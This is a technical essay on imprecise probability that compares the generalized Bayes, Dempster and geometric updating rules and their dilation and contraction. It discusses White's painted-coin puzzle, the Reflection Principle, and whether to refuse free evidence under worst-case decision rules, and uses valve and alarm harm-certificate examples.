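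Before anyone learns a voter's party, the probability that the voter supports Clinton lies between 0.3 and 0.7. "Clinton and Democrat" has a lower probability of 0.1, the share who gave both answers. Its upper probability is 0.5, which also counts the 10 percent who named only Clinton, the 10 percent who named only the Democrats, and the 20 percent who answered neither question. "Democrat" has bounds of 0.3 and 0.7. If the voter turns out to be a Democrat, Dempster's upper probability for Clinton is therefore 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and the geometric rule's lower probability is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33.

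The middle column of the table gives the complete intervals. The right-hand column shows the same calculation for a poll in which everyone answers at least one question, with 12.5 percent giving each of the eight possible responses. By symmetry, the intervals are the same if the voter is a Republican.

| | 20 percent answer neither question | Everyone answers at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the party | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
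| Generalized Bayes | 0.17 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.29 to 0.71 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Geometric rule | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.33 to 0.67 |

Dempster's rule dilates the probability slightly in the first poll and contracts it in the second, while the geometric rule does the opposite. The geometric interval is the same in both polls because the rule ignores everyone who did not name a party. Among those who named the Democrats, a third chose Clinton, a third chose Trump and a third named no candidate, however many other people stayed silent. The rules switch roles when about 11 percent of people answer neither question.

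Gong and Meng find contraction as unsettling as dilation, though it may look like an improvement. If learning a voter's party is certain to rule out a probability of 0.31, they ask, why not rule it out before learning the party?

Gong and Meng prove that, for 2-monotone lower probabilities, Dempster's rule and the geometric rule always give intervals inside the generalized Bayes interval, because each uses only some of the members. So if either rule dilates an event, the generalized Bayes rule does too. They also prove that the generalized Bayes rule dilates an event if one of the other two rules is certain to raise its probability and the other is certain to lower it, as in the module example.

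The other result is that if Dempster's rule or the geometric rule dilates an event on a partition with two outcomes, the other rule contracts it. Suppose the geometric rule dilates A. Its new lower probability after "not B" is then no higher than the old one, so the lower probability of "A and not B" is at most $\underline{P}(A)\,\underline{P}(\text{not }B)$. Dempster's lower probability after B therefore satisfies

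$$\underline{P}_D(A\mid B)=\frac{\underline{P}(A\cup\text{not }B)-\underline{P}(\text{not }B)}{\overline{P}(B)}\ \ge\ \frac{\underline{P}(A)-\underline{P}(A\cap\text{not }B)}{\overline{P}(B)}\ \ge\ \frac{\underline{P}(A)\,\big(1-\underline{P}(\text{not }B)\big)}{\overline{P}(B)}=\underline{P}(A)$$

The first inequality is the definition of 2-monotone, and the second uses the dilation. The last step holds because $1-\underline{P}(\text{not }B)=\overline{P}(B)$. Dempster's rule therefore cannot lower the bottom of the interval after B. The same argument with "not B" in place of B covers the other outcome, and with "not A" in place of A it shows that the top cannot rise. A similar proof works with the two rules exchanged, so switching from one rule to the other to escape dilation always leads to contraction.

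### How the evidence came to be reported

Gelman's example of the boxer and the wrestler shows that the right rule can depend on what a report means. When a witness reports that a fair coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won, regular extension gives the vacuous interval [0, 1] for both the probability that the boxer won and the probability that the coin landed heads.

The mass function puts 1/2 on "heads, and either fighter wins" and 1/2 on "tails, and either fighter wins". Dempster's rule reduces these sets to "heads, and the boxer wins" and "tails, and the wrestler wins". The probability of heads stays at exactly 1/2, and the boxer's probability of winning goes from the vacuous interval to exactly 1/2. It would also become 1/2 if the witness reported that the results did not match. The geometric rule gives no answer, because neither of the original sets lies entirely inside the evidence.

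Gong and Meng point out that the witness could mean two things. The witness may have happened to see both events and noticed that the results matched. That one coincidence gives no information about how good the boxer is, so the vacuous interval for the fight makes sense. Or the witness may know that the coin somehow decides the fight, in which case the boxer's chance must be 1/2, as Dempster's rule implies. On that second reading, "matched" and "did not match" describe two different arrangements rather than two possible results of one observation, so the law of total probability does not connect them.

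An equipment log can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose an indicator light is on half the time, nobody knows how often a valve is open, and the log contains the entry "light agrees with valve". If a technician glanced at both once, we learn little from the entry about how often the valve is open. If the technician traced the wiring and found that one switch controls both, the valve is open half the time.

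Shafer argued in 1985 that updating requires a *protocol*, a statement of what one could have learned as well as what one did learn. Gong and Meng think each updating rule assumes a protocol without stating it. Other writers distinguish *focusing*, which applies unchanged general knowledge to a particular case, from *revision*, which changes the general knowledge itself, but they disagree about which rules belong in which category. Augustin and Schollmeyer count the generalized Bayes rule as focusing and both Dempster's rule and the geometric rule as strong revision, whereas Cuzzolin's *A geometric approach to conditioning belief functions* (2021) derives the geometric rule from focusing. Asking how the report came about is safer than relying on these labels.

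### Learning from complete ignorance

If an event's interval is vacuous at the start, every set with positive mass contains some states in which the event occurs and some in which it does not. The geometric rule never trims these sets, so the interval stays vacuous. Dempster's rule can trim a set so that only one kind of state remains, which is how it narrowed the interval for the boxer's chances.

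Narrowing a vacuous interval can go too far, as Moral shows with two urns. One contains 999 red balls and 1 white ball, and the other contains 1 red ball and 999 white balls. Someone picks an urn by an unknown method and draws a red ball from it. Under the generalized Bayes rule, the probability that the ball came from the mostly red urn can still be anything from 0 to 1. The maximum-likelihood update sets that probability to 1, although the other urn also contains a red ball. Moral considers the first answer too weak and the second too strong.

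Augustin and Schollmeyer describe a compromise called *soft revision*, which keeps every member of the set that gives the evidence a probability of at least α times the evidence's upper probability. Setting α = 0 gives the generalized Bayes rule, and α = 1 gives the maximum-likelihood update. For Moral's urns, α = 0.5 puts the probability of the mostly red urn between 0.999 and 1, and α = 0.01 puts it between about 0.90 and 1. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) proposes moving the whole set part of the way towards its maximum-likelihood members before updating. Moving it halfway also gives 0.999 to 1 for these urns.

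Discarding distributions that gave the evidence a low probability can hide a real danger. In the previous section, the upper bound on the probability of harm rose to 1 because one distribution gave the evidence a probability of one in a billion and made harm certain if that evidence occurred. Soft revision with α = 0.5 discards that distribution and brings the upper bound back to about 0.02. But if the distribution describes a failure that almost never happens and always injures someone, the reduced bound is falsely reassuring.

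Soft revision also violates coherence in Walley's sense, and statisticians disagree about whether that is acceptable. In a comment on Gong and Meng's paper, Wheeler defends the coherent theory, which avoids all the anomalies they describe except dilation. Gong and Meng (2021), in *Let's Be Imprecise in Order to Be Precise*, reply that being unable to leave the vacuous interval is as serious a flaw as incoherence, and they welcome soft revision as a practical tool. Liu and Martin (2021), in *Settle the Unsettling*, offer inferential models as a way to draw valid conclusions without sure loss. Gong and Meng object that requiring validity sometimes leaves only a vacuous answer.

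The table compares the three main rules for 2-monotone lower probabilities and evidence with positive lower probability.

| Rule | Can dilate? | Can contract? | Can cause sure loss? | Can narrow a vacuous interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dempster's | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Geometric | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

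## Whether a wider interval means that knowledge was lost

The generalized Bayes rule avoids sure loss, but it dilates more readily than the other rules. Some philosophers take dilation as evidence against imprecise belief itself, whatever the updating rule. Their best-known argument is a puzzle that Roger White published in 2010.

### White's painted coin

An observer has no idea whether the answer to some question is yes or no. A friend who knows the answer paints over the markings on a fair coin, writing the true answer on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with "yes" showing. The observer can infer that the coin landed heads if and only if the true answer is yes.

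White derives a contradiction from five claims that a user of credal sets seems to accept:

1. Before the toss, the probability that the answer is yes is anywhere from 0 to 1.
2. Before the toss, the probability of heads is exactly 1/2.
3. Once "yes" is showing, heads and a true answer of yes have the same probability, since one cannot occur without the other.
4. Seeing "yes" gives no information about the true answer, so the probability of yes does not change.
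5. Seeing "yes" gives no information about how the coin landed, so the probability of heads does not change.

Together, these claims imply that the interval from 0 to 1 equals the number 1/2. White rejects claim 1 and concludes that the observer should have given yes a probability of 1/2 all along.

The claims are easy to check for each member of the credal set. Suppose a member gives yes a probability of *x*. The coin shows "yes" if it lands heads and the answer is yes, or if it lands tails and the answer is no. The probability of this is x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2, so

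$$P(\text{heads}\mid\text{"yes" shows})=\frac{x/2}{1/2}=x$$

| Probability that the answer is yes | Heads, before looking | Heads, if "yes" shows | Heads, if "no" shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The probability that the answer is yes remains *x* after the toss, so claims 3 and 4 hold for every member. Claim 5 holds only for the member with *x* = 1/2. Under every other member, the coin is independent of the answer but not of which word shows. Gelman's puzzle about the boxer and the wrestler is similar, but the coin in his puzzle might depend on the fight, so the lower probability of the evidence is zero. Here the evidence has probability 1/2 under every member, so division by zero cannot explain the dilation.

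### Whether the painted word is evidence about the coin

The philosopher James M. Joyce replied to White in 2010 by rejecting claim 5. On his view, the painted word is relevant to the coin, but the observer cannot tell in which direction because they know too little about the question. Seeing "yes" is good evidence for heads if yes is probably the true answer, and good evidence for tails if yes is probably false.

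A less extreme case supports Joyce. Suppose the observer thinks the probability of yes is between 0.7 and 0.9. Seeing "yes" raises the probability of heads to between 0.7 and 0.9, and seeing "no" lowers it to between 0.1 and 0.3. The painted word is clearly relevant here, and there is no dilation, because neither interval contains 1/2. If the observer's interval for yes is widened to between 0 and 1, the observer no longer knows whether seeing "yes" should raise or lower the probability of heads, but the word is still relevant.

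The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about groups. The rows of the table could describe three people who agree about the coin but disagree about the question. After looking, they disagree about the coin too, although each has updated correctly. If an individual can be undecided in the way a group can be divided, the individual's interval should widen as the group's does.

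White's supporters could answer that the observer has no more reason to expect yes than no, so the two directions cancel out. But they cancel exactly only if yes and no get equal weight. That weighting comes from the principle of indifference, which users of credal sets reject. The principle also gives different answers depending on how someone lists the alternatives. For a marble of unknown colour, "blue or not blue" gives blue a probability of 1/2, whereas "red, blue or yellow" gives it 1/3.

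Hart and Titelbaum (2015) question the intuition behind claim 5. According to the encyclopedia, they suggest that White's case seems strange because learning an "if and only if" statement has surprising effects even on precise probabilities. Suppose two independent events each have probability 0.8, and someone learns that either both occurred or neither did. This raises the probability of each event to about 0.94, though it may seem that it should change nothing, since the events were equally likely to begin with. The probability that both occurred was 0.64 and the probability that neither did was 0.04, so each event now has probability 0.64/0.68.

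This weakens White's argument by giving a reason to distrust the feeling that the coin's probability should stay at 1/2. It does not explain every case of dilation, because in Walley's example of two coins with an unknown link, the evidence is only the result of the first toss.

### Equal intervals from different sets

White has a second argument, based on the *Reflection Principle*, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. The principle says roughly that people's current probabilities should match what they expect their future ones to be. The observer knows in advance that the interval for heads will be 0 to 1 whichever word shows, so White argues that the observer should adopt that interval before looking. In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey makes the same kind of argument against Joyce, whose account can lead to inconsistent beliefs, Topey argues, when combined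 with Reflection. Topey concludes that defenders of the account must either find a compelling reason to reject Reflection or accept precise probabilities in White's case.

Dilation conflicts with Reflection only if Reflection applies to the interval for the whole credal set, and not just to each member. Each member satisfies Reflection, by the law of total probability. Under the member in the table's last row, for example, the probability of heads will become 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chances, and these average to its current value of 0.5. The interval for the whole set does not match its expected future value.

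Defenders of credal sets reply that the interval only summarizes the set. *The Dispositional Account of Credence* cites Joyce's point that a set of distributions contains more information than the ranges it gives to individual propositions. In White's case, the sets after "yes" and after "no" differ, even though both give heads the interval from 0 to 1. After "yes", every distribution in the set assigns the same probability to heads as to the true answer being yes. After "no", every distribution assigns the same probability to heads as to the true answer being no.

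This difference matters if the observer later looks up the answer. Suppose the answer is yes. If the coin showed "yes", it must have landed heads, and if it showed "no", it must have landed tails. Someone who had kept only the two intervals, 0 to 1 for heads and 0 to 1 for yes, could conclude nothing about how the coin landed. The observer who saw the painted word has therefore gained knowledge that is missing from the interval for heads.

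A bound on the probability of harm can widen even when engineers learn something useful. Suppose exactly one of a plant's hundred valves is stuck, nobody knows which, and an accident will injure someone if the controller relies on that valve. The controller picks a valve at random, so the probability of harm is exactly 0.01. The engineers then learn from the log that it picked valve 37. If the credal set allows any valve to be the stuck one with any probability, the interval becomes 0 to 1, as it would for any other valve. Yet the engineers are better placed than before, because they can now find out whether harm will occur by inspecting valve 37.

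If Reflection applied to intervals, the engineers would have to report 0 to 1 before reading the log, simply because they plan to read it. If they cancelled the plan, they could go back to 0.01. Planning to read a log does not seem to be a good reason to change the probability of harm.

The valve example also illustrates the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's warning that a narrow interval need not reflect much evidence. The original figure of 0.01 was precise because the controller chose at random, even though nobody had tested any particular valve.

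### Changing the rule or restricting the set

In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele consider two ways to avoid dilation: changing the updating rule, and allowing only credal sets that cannot dilate. Neither works well for the painted coin.

Every probability function in the set assigned a probability of 1/2 to "yes" showing, so the maximum-likelihood update discards none of them and the interval for heads still becomes 0 to 1. Soft revision fails to prevent this for the same reason.

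Dempster's rule can keep the probability of heads at 1/2 if someone uses the same kind of mass function as for the boxer and the wrestler. But the rule then gives a probability of exactly 1/2 that the true answer is yes, whichever word shows. This contradicts claim 4, that the toss gives no information about the answer. Anyone could then replace complete ignorance about any question with a probability of 1/2 by having a friend paint and toss a coin.

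Restricting the set conflicts with the other claims. A density ratio set cannot dilate, but it makes the probability of heads imprecise, which contradicts claim 2. If fair coins must keep a probability of exactly 1/2, Wasserman and Seidenfeld's theorem about coin flips implies that avoiding dilation completely requires giving up nontrivial intervals. This is close to White's own conclusion, so it is a weak defence of imprecise probability. Pedersen and Wheeler emphasise a narrower remedy, which is to know that the event and the evidence are independent. That remedy is unavailable here because the painted word and the coin are dependent under almost every member of the set.

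### Accuracy and changes without evidence

A different test is whether widening makes beliefs less accurate. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and contracting arbitrarily*, apply it to people who change their beliefs without new evidence. They use "dilating" for moving from a single distribution to a set that contains it, and "contracting" for moving from a set to one of its members. I call these "arbitrary widening" and "arbitrary narrowing" to avoid confusion with dilation caused by evidence.

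Standard accuracy theories score a probability by its distance from the truth, where a true proposition has the value 1 and a false one has the value 0. Builes and colleagues argue that such theories cannot rule out arbitrary widening. Some of these theories give each credal set a single accuracy score. Under a few common assumptions, for any one probability distribution there is a credal set that is exactly as accurate whatever the world is like, so someone could move from the distribution to that set without losing accuracy.

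Other theories give a credal set a range of accuracy scores, one for each member. One version permits an absurd sequence of changes. For example, Delia assigns probability 0.1 to the existence of intelligent aliens, as her evidence supports, but would enjoy being more confident. She first widens her probability to the interval from 0 to 1, then narrows it to 0.9. Under this version, she has no accuracy-based reason to avoid either step.

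Builes and colleagues instead judge beliefs by the guesses they permit when someone has to choose between options. A guess is forbidden only if every member of the credal set gives some other option a higher probability. Suppose someone thinks rain has probability 0.4 and has to guess either that it will rain or that a fair coin will land heads. Only heads is permitted. If the person widens the probability of rain to between 0.3 and 0.7, guessing rain is permitted too.

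In general, a set of distributions permits every guess that any one of its members permits, and some others. To a person with a single distribution, the extra guesses are all less likely to be right, so arbitrary widening can only make things worse. A person with a set could object to narrowing it to one member only if, on some question, the set gave better guesses according to every member. This never happens, because the set's extra guesses are worse according to the member being adopted. Builes and colleagues conclude that accuracy gives reasons against arbitrary widening but none against arbitrary narrowing.

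The result depends on strong assumptions. The credal set must contain exactly the distributions that agree with the person's judgments about which propositions are more likely than others. That may suit a person's opinions better than a credal set built from engineering limits. The person must also always guess. If people could abstain, someone asked to choose between snow in New York in July and snow in September might decline because both are so unlikely. Guesses would then no longer show which event the person thought more probable, and the argument that precise beliefs are self-recommending would fail.

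The argument does not directly apply to dilation, which involves new evidence, but the same test gives an odd result for the painted coin. Suppose the observer must guess heads or rain, where rain has probability 0.4 and is unrelated to the coin. Before looking, only heads is permitted. After seeing either word, both guesses are permitted, so the observer could guess rain every time. Yet before looking, that plan was worse than always guessing heads under every member of the set.

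Under most members, however, the evidence could improve the guesses. Under the member that gives yes a probability of 0.9, the best strategy is to guess heads after "yes" and rain after "no". Its expected accuracy is 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for always guessing heads. The best way to use the evidence differs between members, and this kind of difference also leads to the cases in which someone would pay to avoid learning something.

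The permission to narrow arbitrarily is the more dangerous result for certificates. After the log names valve 37, an engineer could replace the interval from 0 to 1 with a probability of 0.001 without any inspection, and considerations of accuracy would not rule this out. Builes and colleagues acknowledge that people who avoid options with poorly known probabilities have practical reasons not to narrow their beliefs this way. A certificate is similarly cautious because it depends on the highest probability of harm in the set.

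### Probabilities about probabilities

Some proposals are meant to reduce dilation by adding structure to the credal set. *The Dispositional Account of Credence* represents a person's beliefs by a set of sets of distributions. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (Hibshman and Weninger, 2021) adds probabilities about which distribution in the set is right, then probabilities about those probabilities, and so on. New evidence updates the probabilities at every level.

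Their example concerns whether a fair coin matches a second coin whose probability of heads, *p*, is completely unknown. As with the painted coin, once the fair coin lands heads, the probability of a match goes from exactly 1/2 to the interval from 0 to 1, because it now equals *p*. At the second level, each distribution over the possible values of *p* then gives a match a probability equal to its average value of *p*. Only the distribution that puts all its weight on *p* = 1 has an average of 1, whereas infinitely many distributions have any given average strictly between 0 and 1.

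Hibshman and Weninger describe this as less dilation, because the extreme values have less support. But the interval at the second level is still 0 to 1, so a bound that uses the highest value does not improve. They conjecture that as the level increases, almost all distributions converge to a uniform distribution over the original credal set. The probability of the match would then stay at about 1/2. They support this with finite simulations, not a proof.

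Even if the conjecture is true, "almost all" still allows some extreme distributions. Ignoring them would amount to choosing a single uniform prior. In another of their examples, an urn contains 100 red, yellow and blue balls in unknown proportions. Under the uniform prior, drawing one red ball and putting it back raises the probability of red on the next draw from 1/3 to about 0.51. This is ordinary Bayesian learning from a precise prior, and that prior needs the same kind of defence as White's principle of indifference. Extra levels can lower a harm bound only if there is also a reason to exclude or discount the distributions that produce that bound.

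### Estimates of a risk and prices for a bet

Gong and Meng think dilation is more troubling under some interpretations of the interval than others. If the interval estimates an unknown true probability, a guarantee that it will widen is counterproductive, because the aim is usually to narrow it. If the ends of the interval are betting prices, the widening is much less serious, because a person with a wider interval just turns down more bets, which does not violate coherence.

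For example, before reading the log, an insurer might insure against the valve accident at any price above one cent per dollar of cover. After learning that the controller picked valve 37, it would demand a full dollar. No customer would pay that, so the insurer would make no sale and lose nothing.

When the upper bound on the probability of harm rises from 0.01 to 1 in the valve example, the plant has not become more dangerous and the engineers do not know less than they did. A regulator may conclude otherwise, because they will naturally take "the probability of harm is at most 0.01" as an estimate of how dangerous the plant is.

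The first figure is the failure rate when the controller picks valves at random, and it remains correct after anyone reads the log. The second is the risk of failure for valve 37 alone. The figure of 0.01 was never an estimate of that risk, so the wider interval is not a worse version of the same estimate. A certificate should state which of the two risks it covers, so that readers don't compare figures for different risks.

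The betting interpretation is also less reassuring for a plant operator than for an insurer. An insurer can turn down a bet without losing anything, but shutting down a plant that supplies oxygen to a hospital could injure people too.

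## Whether dilation makes free evidence worth refusing

Dilation can change whether an operator runs or stops a plant. Because the operator can predict that the bounds will widen, they may seem better off not looking at the evidence, a problem that people with a single prior never face.

### Good's theorem

Frank Ramsey sketched the idea that free evidence is worth having in unpublished work, and Leonard Savage proved a version of it before I. J. Good's 1967 paper made it famous. Suppose someone has to choose an action *a* with payoff u(a), and can first find out which outcome of a partition B₁, …, Bₙ occurred. By the law of total probability,

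$$\max_a E[u(a)]=\max_a\sum_i P(B_i)\,E[u(a)\mid B_i]\ \le\ \sum_i P(B_i)\,\max_a E[u(a)\mid B_i]$$

The left side is the expected payoff of choosing without looking. The right side is the expected payoff of looking and then choosing the best action for the outcome observed. The right side cannot be smaller, because someone who has looked can still take the action they would have taken without looking. The two sides are equal only if the same action is best after every possible outcome.

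For example, a ticket costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the second of Walley's two coins lands heads. If the coins are known to match 90 percent of the time, buying the ticket before the first toss gains 0.1 on average. Waiting to see the first toss is better, because the ticket is then worth 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails. Someone who buys it only after heads gains 0.5 half the time, or 0.25 on average.

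Pedersen and Wheeler point out that the proof requires not only a single prior but also that the person be certain they will update by Bayes' rule, keep the same preferences and choose the action with the highest expected payoff.

### Paying not to look

Now suppose nobody knows how the coins are linked. A common rule for choosing with a credal set is to judge each action by its worst case, meaning its lowest expected payoff under any member of the set. Before the first toss, the second coin has an even chance of heads under every member, so the ticket's expected gain is still 0.1. After either result, the probability that the second coin lands heads ranges from 0 to 1. In the worst case the ticket is worthless and the buyer loses 0.4, so a person following this rule refuses it.

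Someone who foresees this expects to gain 0.1 by buying now and nothing by waiting, so they would pay up to 0.1 not to see the first toss. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, report that Seidenfeld pointed out this behaviour and regarded it as a flaw in choosing by the worst case after seeing the evidence.

The same person may even accept a certain loss. Pedersen and Wheeler describe a choice between paying 50 cents and taking a bet that wins a dollar if an event E occurs and loses a dollar otherwise. E occurs when a fair coin toss matches an uncertain event G. Before the toss, E has probability 1/2, so the bet breaks even on average and is the better choice. After seeing the result, the person knows only that the probability of E could be as low as 0.1, where the bet would lose 80 cents on average. A cautious person therefore pays the 50 cents, whichever way the coin landed.

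These are failures of *dynamic consistency*. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) define it roughly as the requirement that if someone would prefer one plan to another whatever they learned, they should already prefer it before learning anything. The ticket buyer violates this by preferring to buy beforehand but to refuse after either heads or tails.

The two refusals rely on worst cases that can't both be true. After heads, the worst case is that the coins always differ, and after tails, the worst case is that they always match. Grünwald and Halpern describe two games against a bookie who picks a distribution from the set. If the bookie must fix the link before the first toss, buying the ticket gains 0.1 on average whatever the link is. If the bookie can choose the link after seeing the first toss, he can make the second coin land tails every time,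 and refusing is correct.

An alarm does not change a plant's wiring, so the first game is usually the better model of an accident. The second game is closer to a situation where an attacker sees a test result before deciding what to do.

### Choosing a complete plan in advance

One remedy is to choose a plan before the evidence arrives and keep to it. There are four plans for the ticket. As before, β is the probability that both coins land heads, and β can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

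| Plan | Expected gain | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Buy after either result | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Buy only after heads | β − 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Buy only after tails | 0.3 − β | −0.2 |
| Never buy | 0 | 0 |

The best plan is to buy after either result. Free evidence cannot reduce the value of the best plan, because the person can always choose a plan that ignores the evidence and takes any action available without it. So Good's conclusion still holds when the person judges by the worst case across a set of probabilities, provided they judge whole plans from the start.

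The plan is difficult to carry out. Once the first coin has landed heads, the ticket may be certain to lose. If so, the coins always differ, and the ticket would have been certain to win after tails, but tails is no longer possible. Many decision theorists accept *consequentialism*, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Someone who keeps to the plan because of its value across both results violates that principle.

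### When ignoring evidence is the best plan

The best plan for the ticket does not depend on the first toss. Grünwald and Halpern (2004) proved this more generally. Suppose someone knows the exact probabilities of the events that determine the payoff, and the credal set allows every possible relationship between those events and the evidence. Then the plan with the best worst case is to take whichever action was best before the evidence arrived, whatever it shows.

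Ignoring the evidence has the same expected payoff under every member of the set. One member makes the evidence independent of the events that matter, and under that member no plan has a higher expected payoff than ignoring the evidence. So no plan can have a better worst case.

In their example, a doctor is deciding whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor has no idea which. Many doctors would ignore the address, and the result supports that choice.

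The result is harder to accept for an alarm. Suppose harm has probability 0.001 on a given day, an alarm has probability 0.01, and the link between them is unknown. A day of operation is worth 1, and harm is worth −100. Running the plant every day has an expected value of 0.9 a day under every distribution in the set. Stopping whenever the alarm sounds gives up 0.01 of operation and might prevent no harm, so its lowest expected value is 0.89. An operator who compares these worst cases in advance should therefore ignore the alarm.

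Someone who updates first would stop after an alarm, because the probability of harm could then be 0.1. That worst case assumes the alarm catches every harm, whereas someone planning in advance worries that the alarm is useless. In this example, a plan to stop after an alarm has the better worst case only if the *lower* probability of harm after an alarm is above 0.01. Operators usually know that an alarm makes harm considerably more likely, and the credal set should reflect that knowledge before anyone uses the set to justify ignoring alarms.

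The result can also fail if the payoff depends on the evidence itself. Suppose someone has to predict an event of probability 1/2. A wrong prediction brings a loss of 1, or 2 if the evidence also pointed the wrong way. Ignoring the evidence can bring an average loss as high as 1. Following the evidence with probability 1/3 and going against it with probability 2/3 brings an average loss of exactly 2/3, however the evidence and the event are related. In their later paper, Grünwald and Halpern describe a variation on the Monty Hall problem in which the best plan is neither to ignore the evidence nor to update on it, even after merging some of its possible results.

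Ignoring evidence has one advantage even when it isn't the best plan. If the payoff doesn't depend on the evidence, the person's average loss will match the average loss they expect. Grünwald and Halpern call this *reliability*. It applies to the average over all occasions, not to the average over only those when an alarm sounds.

Putting a uniform prior over the possible relationships between the evidence and the event is not always safer than ignoring the evidence. In one example, the evidence is unrelated to the event, and the two kinds of wrong prediction carry losses of 1 and 1.4. After four observations, someone using a uniform prior has an expected loss about 14 percent higher than someone who ignores the evidence. But if the evidence always matches the event, the person who ignores it is wrong half the time, while the person using the uniform prior predicts correctly.

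### Rectangular sets

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed restricting the credal set instead. A set is *rectangular* for a partition if it contains every distribution that combines one member's probabilities for the outcomes with any member's updated probabilities after each outcome. The updated probabilities can come from different members for different outcomes.

In a rectangular set, the lower probability of an event A is an average of its updated lower probabilities. For some member P*,

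$$\underline{P}(A)=\sum_i P^*(B_i)\,\underline{P}(A\mid B_i)$$

The updated lower probabilities therefore cannot all be below the original, which rules out strict dilation. Epstein and Schneider showed that rectangularity also guarantees dynamic consistency if every member of the set assigns every outcome a positive probability. Under the same condition, Grünwald and Halpern proved that a plan has the best worst case beforehand exactly when it has the best worst case after each result.

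Making a set of distributions rectangular can discard information someone already had. For Walley's coins, combining "always match" after heads with "always differ" after tails gives a distribution under which the second coin always lands heads. The opposite combination makes it always land tails. The prior probability that the second coin lands heads therefore widens from exactly 1/2 to the interval from 0 to 1. The ticket buyer is now consistent only because they refuse the ticket from the start.

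In the alarm example, the rectangular set includes a distribution in which the probability of harm is as high as possible both after an alarm and after silence. This raises the upper bound on the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.002 before any alarm has sounded. If the evidence is instead the last three digits of the serial number, the bound rises to 1.

The set also has to be rectangular for the particular evidence someone expects. If an inspector adds the serial number to the list of things to check, the engineers have to enlarge their credal set before the inspection. Merely planning to look at something can therefore change the current probability of harm, the same odd consequence that comes from applying Reflection to intervals.

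### When better evidence is always worth more

Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, identifies sets for which someone who updates first and then chooses by the worst case never wants to refuse evidence. For example, a regulator might be deciding whether to approve a policy for one population after a study of another. The policy's effect in the study population is −2 or 2, with equal probability. Its effect in the regulator's population is within 1 of that figure, and the study's data indicate the correct sign with probability *p*.

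Suppose the regulator also believes that the effect in their own population is zero on average. Before the data arrive, the expected loss from approval is exactly 0. If the regulator updates on each possible result and assumes the worst case, the expected loss from approval, averaged over the results, is 2p − 1. This is 0 for useless data (p = 1/2) and 1 for perfect data (p = 1), so approval looks worse as the study gets more accurate.

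The regulator's belief about the average causes this. It implies that if the effect is −3 in the bad case, it must be 3 in the good case. But after perfect data, the worst possible effect is −3 in the bad case and 1 in the good case, a combination the regulator had ruled out. If the regulator drops the belief and allows any effect within the limits, the loss from approval is 1 before the data and averages 1 afterwards.

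Lim's condition, *partially identified ambiguity*, excludes such links. Under this condition, states that the data cannot tell apart form a group. Each group has a precise probability, and the distribution within one group can vary without restricting the distribution within any other. Lim proves that if all distributions in a suitably well-behaved set agree on the probabilities of the data, then averaging the updated sets gives back the original set if and only if this condition holds.

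Under that condition, a more informative experiment is at least as valuable as a less informative one in every decision problem. One experiment is more informative than another if adding random noise to its results could produce the other's results. An experiment that reveals nothing is the least informative, so free evidence is never worth refusing.

Walley's two-coin example fails the condition because a high probability of heads on the second coin after one result of the first requires a low probability after the other result. Removing that link gives the rectangular set, but it also removes the assumption that the second coin is fair.

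For some credal sets, however, the condition is less demanding. The contamination set with ε = 0.01 gave a harm bound of 0.01099, which rose to 0.0208 after an irrelevant coin toss. If the engineer instead fixes the probability of heads at 1/2 and mixes in 1 percent of unknown risk separately for heads and for tails, the harm bound stays at 0.01099 after the toss. To do this, the engineer has to be sure that the coin's probabilities are right even for hazards the risk model missed, which is reasonable for a coin but much less so for an alarm.

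### Updates that remember the plan

Another way to restore consistency is to let the update depend on the payoffs in outcomes that did not occur. Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1991 paper describes a family of such rules. Under each rule, the person assumes a particular payoff for the cases where the evidence would have been different, then compares the remaining actions as parts of the complete plan. Assuming the best possible payoff in those cases gives the maximum-likelihood update.

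*Ambiguous Information and Dilation* (Shishkin and Ortoleva, 2019) discusses a related proposal by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff, whose rule makes people carry out the plan that was best at the start. One way to do this for the ticket is to keep only members with β of at least 0.2 after heads and at most 0.3 after tails. The second coin then has at least a 0.4 chance of heads after either result, so buying the ticket is never worse than refusing it. But the other members are discarded only because keeping them would lead people to abandon the plan, not because the evidence counts against them, so engineers should not use the remaining ones to calculate a harm bound.

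*Infra-Bayesianism*, which the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, keeps every member of the set. After the evidence, each member keeps its original probabilities for the states that remain possible, without rescaling them to add up to 1. Each member also gets an added number, equal to the expected payoff it assigned to the outcomes that did not occur. A final rescaling applies equally to the whole set and does not affect which action is best.

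Suppose the plan was to buy after either result, and the first coin lands heads. Under a member with a given β, buying after heads contributes β − 0.2 and the purchase that would have followed tails contributes 0.3 − β, so the total is always 0.1. Refusing now would leave only 0.3 − β, which could be as low as −0.2, so buying is better. But if the plan had been to refuse after tails, the contribution from tails would be 0, and the person would also refuse after heads. With this update, people stick to a good plan, but they still have to find it by comparing complete plans at the start.

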